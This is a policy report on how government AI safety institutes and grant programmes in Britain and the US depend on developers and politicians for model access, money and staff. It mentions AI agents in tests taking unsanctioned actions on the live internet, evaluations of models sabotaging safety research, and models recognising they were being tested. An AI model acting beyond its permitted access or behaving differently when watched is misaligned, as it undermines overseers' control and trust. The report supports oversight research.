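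Secure facilities also have to keep models from acting outside them, and governments need this containment as much as companies do. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed in August that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The simplest protection is a computer with no outside connection, but an agent that can't download a tool or look up a manual may fail for reasons unrelated to its abilities. This is a serious problem in a test of hacking skill, but it matters less to alignment researchers, who mostly want to know what a model will try to do. They can learn that just as well from a copy of a website on an isolated network, provided the model can't tell it from the real one.

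## Dependence on AI developers for models, money and staff

Neither Britain nor the United States has a general law that requires developers to give the government unreleased models, though a government can build a secure computer to run them on. Developers also help to pay for public alignment research and employ many of the people who could do it. A team that depends on a company for models, money or staff has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

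### Levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, researchers can send a model queries and read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and lets researchers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). White-box access covers everything that happens inside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to a company's training data, source code, logs and internal documents.

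| What the developer provides | Alignment experiments it allows |
|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Counting how often a model cheats or deceives; attacking its safeguards |
| The model's full written reasoning | Telling a mistake from deliberate sabotage, if the reasoning is truthful |
| Fine-tuning and some internal data | Training a model to reveal abilities it may be hiding |
| All internal activity and the weights | Building deception detectors, or altering the activity to see how behaviour changes |
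| Training data, code and earlier versions | Finding what taught a model to misbehave, then training it again without that |

AISI's alignment tests are harder to interpret without access to a model's written reasoning. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers gave models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. They could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. If GPT-5 had returned a faulty analysis, they would have had less evidence for judging whether the fault was deliberate.

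The tests gave some initial evidence that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did not tend to sabotage. But when asked, both Claude models tested could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use. With white-box access, the researchers could have looked for signs that a model had recognised the test without saying so, and perhaps suppressed that recognition to see whether the model still behaved well.

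AISI gets its models through voluntary agreements. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* says OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shared models with AISI before release. CAISI has similar agreements. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and the parties had renegotiated them by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). No common standard sets out what such agreements should provide. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes companies setting the terms ad hoc for different partners.

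Grantees usually have only black-box access to commercial models, under terms of use that generally forbid attacks on safeguards. DOE laboratories may be able to get more access. In 2025, OpenAI put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. But permission to use a model for physics may not extend to studying its internals, and an alignment team at Los Alamos would have to negotiate for that separately.

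### The model that Anthropic withheld from AISI

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards, only to approved organisations on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had not let AISI test the model, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and British officials feared a wider "protectionist shift" among US companies.

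When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons, Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it might also help address them. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* also reported a Cabinet Office statement that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Neither reply explained why AISI didn't have the model.

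AISI, whose director is Henry de Zoete, wrote in a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but it had said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

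On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

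The White House changed its mind on 11 October, after British ministers had lobbied for access at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so it is unclear whether AISI ever tested Mythos 5.1. He warned that a country reliant on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

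Britain's access depended on the White House as well as on Anthropic's goodwill. Foreign grantees had already faced the same problem. In June, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models, according to the University of Surrey. Academics with ordinary paid accounts would have lost access in both Britain and the US.

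A DOE laboratory would have been the safest of the three arrangements in September, because the White House wanted its own agencies to test the models first. Only American laboratories have this advantage. If Britain moved AISI's alignment researchers into a British national laboratory, they would be just as exposed to the next American restriction as they are now.

### How far open-weight models are a substitute

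A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Anyone with enough computing power can then fine-tune the model and read its internal activity, and other researchers can repeat the experiments. For much of interpretability research, an open model is better than a closed one that a company lends for two weeks.

Open models are also closer to closed ones than they used to be. The AI Security Institute found that the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A method for detecting deception that fails on an open model is unlikely to be reliable on the best closed one, so researchers can reject many bad methods without any company's help.

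However, the measured gap is between released models. In their letter to Burnham, De Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, Inc. Russia reported. If a company kept a model in-house for four months, an open model that trailed by four to seven months at release would be eight to eleven months behind what the company's staff were using. The longer gap matters most for alignment problems that appear only above some level of ability.

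Researchers also can't tell from an open model whether a particular company has aligned its own product, which limited the midtraining study by Baines and colleagues. Most developers of open models don't publish their training data, so researchers who want to know where a behaviour came from often have to train a much smaller model themselves.

### Company money in grants and laboratories

AISI's in-house researchers depend on AI developers less for money than for models or staff, because the Treasury funds them. But their department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, still wants developers' help with economic growth. In February 2025, it announced AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth in the same press release. A minister may not welcome a damaging report about a company's model while hoping that the company will invest in Britain.

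The Alignment Project depends more on AI developers. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's £27 million and enough for 12 grants of average size. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Anthropic was among the first backers, and Microsoft joined alongside OpenAI in February 2026, but the government's announcements gave no separate figures for Anthropic or Microsoft. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so all four companies have an interest in what the research finds.

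The companies had no part in AISI's selection process. OpenAI said that its contribution did not influence the choice and only allowed more vetted projects to receive money. The winners included the critical midtraining study, which is some evidence that the separation worked.

The pressure would be greater in a second round of funding. Officials who had come to expect a fifth of their budget from OpenAI would not need to be told to avoid projects the company might dislike. A multi-year pledge, paid in advance, would reduce this problem while still letting them accept the money. Philanthropic funding is not fully independent of AI developers either. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which pays for Resolution, was an early investor in Anthropic.

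AI developers are suppliers and partners to the DOE laboratories more than donors. In December 2025 the department signed memoranda on the Genesis Mission with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Google DeepMind offered scientists at all 17 laboratories early access to some of its research tools. Anthropic offered Claude, along with engineers to help build software for the department.

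Congress still pays the scientists, so a laboratory would survive a dispute with any of these companies. But a director whose fusion and materials teams use Claude every day might hesitate to let a small alignment team publish an attack on it. The team could publish such work more easily in a laboratory that used several companies' models, because losing any one supplier would do little harm.

### Moves between companies and government

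The British government presents its recruits from industry as a strength. In a parliamentary answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, it said that AISI draws technical talent from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving had worked at two of the three, and Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI. Such people know how the companies train their models and where to look for faults, but they also have friends at the companies and may own shares in them.

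People also move from government to AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, a committee that then reviewed former ministers' jobs considered Sunak's role at Anthropic. It noted that he had introduced policies that "could be seen as beneficial" to a company like Anthropic and had seen a great deal of sensitive information in office. It allowed the job on conditions, including that he not lobby the government for Anthropic until two years after leaving office.

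Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was chair of ARIA, which funds the Safeguarded AI programme, when he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He planned to keep both posts. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford had resigned from ARIA by 7 September.

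Anthropic had said that Clifford would step aside from any ARIA business involving the company, under an arrangement with the department in charge. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked what the arrangement was and how officials had assessed the conflict before they approved it. Stepping aside works when a conflict affects only a few decisions, but much of ARIA's research involves AI, so it is hard to say which decisions would not have concerned Anthropic.

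The rules are stricter for some researchers than for others:

- British civil servants must declare interests that could conflict with their work. After leaving, they may need approval for a new job if they had official dealings with the employer. Departments can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying, usually for a year or two at most.
- US federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, with exemptions for small holdings. A CAISI researcher with a large stake in OpenAI would normally have to sell it or stay away from OpenAI's models. The same law applies to someone who is negotiating for a job there.
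- Scientists employed by contractors at the DOE laboratories are outside that criminal law. They follow their employer's policy, which the department's contract requires it to have.
- Grantees mostly follow their university's rules, which tend to require disclosure and leave the rest to a manager. Andrew Koh's affiliation with Google DeepMind didn't prevent him from working on a project with Alignment Project money.

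None of these rules deals well with the jobs researchers hope to get next, because disclosure forms don't cover applications they haven't made yet. Someone on a two-year contract at AISI, or a doctoral student on a grant, may expect to apply to Anthropic or Google DeepMind afterwards. A researcher with a permanent job at a DOE laboratory has less reason to worry about what a developer thinks, which is probably the laboratories' best claim to independence.

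### Whether AISI's reliance on goodwill softens its findings

Cooperation with developers has let institutes get faults fixed before a model is released. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. A university team without early access could have found these faults only after the model was available to millions of people.

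Developers also give AISI versions of their models that the public never sees. On 1 December 2026, AISI published tests of two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled. Testing the public versions might have shown mainly how often the models refuse. The models had to take control of part of a simulated company network called Zero Energy, starting without a login. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

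One worry is that AISI may soften its reports to keep its access to developers' models. Suppose each harsh report carries a 5% chance that the developer stops sharing models. After ten such reports, the chance that it has stopped is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). A director who believed this might delay a report or choose milder words without ever deciding to protect the company. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because they see only what AISI publishes.

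*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model, so they may not learn of a refusal. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper. In January 2026 an MP asked which developers had given AISI their latest models before release, and Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

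Despite this dependence, AISI has published unwelcome findings. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions on the internet during AISI's tests in July. AISI disclosed the incident in August, embarrassing both itself and Anthropic, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) returned to it in November. A few weeks after the disclosure, Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model from every organisation outside the United States. The disclosure probably had little to do with this decision, since the restriction was not limited to AISI and the White House soon asked OpenAI to hold back models too.

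The Zero Energy results are weaker evidence of independence, since a company may not mind reading that its model is extremely capable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports several caveats from AISI. The simulated network had no human defenders, some of its standard protections were off, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These caveats don't look like an attempt to soften the results, because AISI also warned that the models might do better with a larger budget or a human guide.

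There is less evidence from the United States. CAISI published its criticisms of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with which it had no relationship to protect, but it shares results with American developers in confidence. The best-known result of DOE's work with a developer is the nuclear classifier, and Anthropic supplied its performance figures. Grantees who use only open models have the least to fear from any company, but they can't say much about the models most people use.

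### Rights of access and embedded evaluators

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring AI developers by law to give access to their models, instead of relying on their goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through ordinary queries or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

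The Commission can use this power to check whether a developer is complying with the law or to investigate serious risks. It couldn't demand a model's weights just to test a research idea about deception. It would also have trouble using the power on a model like Mythos 5.1, since the Act covers models that companies put on the European market. For alignment research, the power would be most useful after something had gone wrong, when investigators could ask for records of what a model had learned in training.

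British MPs want something similar. Their committee lists the lack of legal powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses in the UK's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee would give enforcement to a new regulator and leave AISI to supply technical evidence. This separation could help AISI keep talking informally with developers' engineers, though the engineers would soon realise that anything they told AISI might reach the regulator.

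A British law could stop a company from choosing to refuse access, but it could not make the company break American export rules, which were the obstacle in June. To address those rules, the University of Surrey recommends government-to-government guarantees of access instead of commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would be only as reliable as the relationship between the two governments, but putting it in writing would at least make a sudden withdrawal more awkward.

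As a remedy, developers have offered to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, these groups can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained versions of a model, and can question the engineers responsible.

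OpenAI's agreements give nonprofits and companies, rather than a government, the outside-the-box access that alignment researchers have mostly lacked. Apollo will study whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI was under political pressure at the time and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord on AI.

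But OpenAI picked the four evaluators, and an experiment in India suggests that this matters. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules for some of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to cut their pollution.

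The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which change helped most. An AI evaluator with a reputation to lose may also be harder to influence than a local pollution auditor. Governments could still copy the whole arrangement by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a levy on all the large developers, and sending staff from AISI or CAISI into the companies to repeat a sample of the tests.

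## Political control and continuity of funding

Evaluators picked and paid by a government have less reason to please a developer, but ministers can replace them, redirect them or stop them publishing. Ministers have the same power over a research team in their own department. Suppose the team finds that a popular American model hides its mistakes from users, in the same week that a minister is announcing a new data centre with the model's developer. The minister, unlike the developer, can order the team to hold back its paper, and the head of the team may hold it back without being told to if they expect that order.

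Ministers answer to voters for how they spend public money, so some of their control over research is legitimate. After a series of cyber-attacks, for example, they may reasonably ask their own staff for more work on hacking. But the same control lets them suppress an inconvenient result or end a line of research before it has produced anything. Slow research is especially vulnerable to cancellation. Debate took eight years to get from the first proposal to a corrected proof. If there is a 10% chance each year that a government will abandon a programme, the programme has about a 43% chance of lasting eight years (0.9^8).

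Politicians can also influence what counts as alignment. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent the American institute's outside partners a new research agreement. It no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Researchers could do useful technical work on this, but the answers they treated as biased might change with the president.

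### CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026, Collin Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of the Commerce Department's centre, then still called CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised he had worked at Anthropic.

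The administration's dispute with Anthropic probably mattered more than the conflict of interest a director has when judging a former employer's models. In February, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The centre had also employed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of safety since 2024, even though he had a similar conflict of interest.

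Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns the same month and resigned in July. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall's departure is therefore weaker evidence of political pressure than Burns's. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

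The order to stop publishing came while Fall was in charge. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported the order on 10 June, citing The Wall Street Journal. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave it, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre a year earlier, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

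Senator Budd questioned the order on 26 June, in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. The Associated Press dates the questions from Congress to August. That month, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides who may use advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They were concerned with sudden limits on access, not the centre's missing reports, but they too complained that outsiders couldn't see how the government made its decisions.

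The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued the administration under freedom of information law for documents on its voluntary testing framework, and the two reached an agreement in September. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

By October the White House wanted more direct control of the centre, now called CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, the Associated Press quoted two former officials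 who said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be a looser version of the same arrangement.

Eleven days later, Cairncross lost his own job. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that President Trump thought he lacked the credentials for it, and that replacing him was one of the first tasks of the new chief of staff, Stephen Miller. Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force in early October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its leaders were to report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, Miller's predecessor. Within seven weeks, Cairncross and Wiles, two of the people best placed to take the centre's findings to the president, had both left their posts.

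### Whether closeness to the president helps

Critics interviewed by the Associated Press fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also thinks that treating model safety as a national security matter gives the president too much discretion and secrecy. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and the influence of outside interests have already undermined trust in federal oversight of AI.

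These critics warned that reports could be altered but did not cite a known case. Their complaint about secrecy is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. As long as CAISI publishes no reports on leading models, outsiders can't tell whether its findings have changed.

Others argue that working closely with the White House could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. This is plausible for a body with $10 million a year in a department that has many other responsibilities. Britain's experience also supports it. Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and the Cabinet Office credits her with helping to build the institute's technical research. But AISI kept publishing while it was close to the prime minister, whereas CAISI has already lost its public reports and the extra money is still only hoped for.

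An outside partner has since published some research for the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, built the questions with CAISSI and tried them on about 30 models. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a dangerous use. A partner can therefore continue to publish some results when the government's own reports stop. But Meta owns nearly half of Scale, so relying on Scale restores some of the dependence on developers that government testing was supposed to avoid.

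### AISI under three prime ministers

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could rename it, merge it or close it without a vote in Parliament. So far they have made only mild changes. The 2025 renaming removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit but kept alignment. The institute has survived three prime ministers and a change of governing party. Henry de Zoete, one of its two directors, advised a Conservative prime minister and now works for a Labour government. Such a move between parties would be hard to imagine at CAISI.

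Several of AISI's leaders left in 2026, but unlike Burns, both Leung and Irving did so for personal reasons. Departures like these can still disrupt research, but they don't suggest that ministers are choosing scientists for their politics.

AISI's funding is also more predictable than CAISI's. The 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets for three years, to March 2029. The £240 million that AISI received that year would last about 3.6 years at £66 million a year. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the additional £120 million on 24 October 2026. If the government spread it over three years, AISI would have another £40 million a year, or about 60% more.

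Ministers can also redirect an institute by giving it more money for one kind of work. They announced the £120 million as part of a response to cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, along with £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. If AISI spent all of the £120 million on testing, its alignment researchers would keep their jobs but have less influence over the institute's work. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. If ministers gave it regulatory duties as well, those duties would also compete with research for staff.

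A new government can also cancel a plan meant to last several years. In August 2024, the new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by the Conservatives, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, and said that the Conservatives had never set the money aside. Ten months later, it promised up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh machine. Both governments said they wanted more AI research, but a researcher whose experiments depended on the original machine could have lost most of a year.

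### Proposals for a basis in law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make the American centre a permanent unit of NIST, and the House science committee advanced a bill to do this in June 2026. Similar bills had lapsed at the end of the previous Congress. Such a law would make it much harder for a president to close the centre or transfer its work to the White House by order. Congress would still have to vote on the budget, and the law would protect the director and the right to publish only if it had separate clauses on them.

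The five Democratic senators also want a law, but theirs would set out how the government evaluates models and limits access to them. It would mainly protect companies and their customers from sudden decisions. CAISSI's researchers would benefit indirectly, because officials would find it harder to ignore a test that the law required.

In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, proposed using new AI legislation to turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Such a body usually has its own board and runs its own affairs, while ministers set its budget and appoint its chair. With that status, AISI's managers could approve a paper without asking the department. Two years later, AISI was still a directorate of the department.

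The 2022 act that created ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, lets ministers give it directions only on national security grounds and prevents them from dissolving it for ten years. Under a similar act, AISI's alignment team could plan work that continues past two elections.

Researchers employed in government can sit in on confidential discussions and correct an official before a decision, which is much of the case for employing them there. If a law made AISI an arm's-length body, its staff would probably hear about some of those decisions later. A narrower law could leave AISI in the department and protect only its publications and the appointment of its director, which seems a better fit for a body that also has to advise ministers.

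### Whether grants and laboratories are safer

In 2025, the US government ended funding for outside research on a large scale. By early June, NIH had terminated 2,100 research grants worth about $9.5 billion, according to an open letter from its staff. The National Science Foundation ended more than 1,500, many of them on diversity or misinformation. Federal rules let an agency end an award that no longer fits its priorities, even when the researchers work for universities.

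Courts gave research grants only partial protection. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that many of the NIH's grant cancellations were illegal. In August, the Supreme Court let the agency withhold the money while the case continued, because five of the nine justices thought claims for payment belonged in a different court. The same month, President Trump ordered agencies to have political appointees review new grants and to write terms that made grants easier to end. Alignment research was not a target in 2025, but these powers would apply to it too.

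Cancelling a grant harms some grantees less than closing a government team harms its members. A professor who loses a grant normally keeps their post and can apply elsewhere, although a postdoctoral researcher on the same project may not. Government researchers could lose their jobs, their clearances and their access to unreleased models in the same week. Grants can also stop without hostility from politicians, as the Alignment Project's missing second round shows.

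Congress votes on the DOE laboratories' budget every year, which has sometimes helped them. For 2026, the White House proposed cutting the budget of the department's Office of Science by about 14%, but Congress slightly increased it. Contractor-run laboratories can also operate on unspent money for a while. Most of them stayed open during the 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025, when NIST furloughed many of its federal employees.

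However, Congress mostly funds broad programmes, and officials have some freedom to choose between projects within them. Gil denies that his office is diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission, according to Zhang. Even if he is right, scientists elsewhere in the department now have to compete with the president's favourite programme, and alignment researchers would too.

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory shows what can happen when a laboratory's main subject falls out of political favour. It laid off 114 people in May 2025, citing new federal directives and budget changes, among other reasons. In December, the Department of Energy (DOE) renamed it the National Laboratory of the Rockies. An alignment team at a DOE laboratory would be well protected from a few weeks' interruption in funding, but much less protected from a new administration that disliked its subject.

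### Which safeguards address which risks

| What politicians might do | Most relevant safeguard | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| End or shrink a programme | Several years' money, paid in advance where possible | Change what later money is for |
| Hold back or soften findings | A right to publish after a fixed period | Classify the findings or avoid commissioning the study |
| Dismiss a director who disagrees | A fixed term, with dismissal only if the legislature consents | Cut the director's staff and budget |
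| Redirect all the work at once | Funding from bodies that answer to different governments or donors | Press each body separately |

A right to publish offers little protection unless someone can enforce it. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is legally required to put its annual reports online, but in 2026 it withdrew them from public view. An official cited the risk that adversaries could use AI to find weaknesses in American forces. The defence secretary had earlier cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Members of Congress could protest only after the reports had been withdrawn.

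A better rule might let an alignment team publish after 60 days unless an official gave a security reason in writing. A committee of legislators would see every reason and could question the official in private. This wouldn't prevent every abuse, but it would stop a department from delaying a paper indefinitely without explaining why to anyone.

Senate confirmation does not prevent a director's early removal. The Trump administration removed Susan Monarez as head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention less than a month after her confirmation. Her lawyers said she had refused to approve unscientific directives, according to TRT World's *Trump administration sacks CDC director after less than a month in office*. Confirmation doesn't guarantee expertise either. Senators approved Cairncross after questioning his lack of cybersecurity experience.

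Britain has a stronger model in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the economic forecasts that the government uses. The chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss the office's leaders. Parliament could apply the same rule to AISI's director. Such a rule would be less secure in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 2025 repeatedly let President Trump remove heads of independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals.

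Money paid in advance is the best protection for alignment theory, since a researcher who already has five years' salary can ignore most political changes. Spreading money across several programmes also helps. If three programmes each had a 10% chance of ending every year, at least one would have about an 82% chance of lasting eight years, compared with 43% for one alone. But this assumes that the risks are independent. NIH, the National Science Foundation and the DOE laboratories all answer to the same president, so a grant from each would offer much less protection than that. The Canadian grants in the Alignment Project are a better example of spreading the risk, because a British minister can't cancel them.

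Publication rights and the involvement of foreign governments give less protection to research that uses secret intelligence. Officials can often justify withholding the results, and a foreign government may never see the intelligence. For a team that does this work, the rules on who can dismiss its director matter more than a right to publish.
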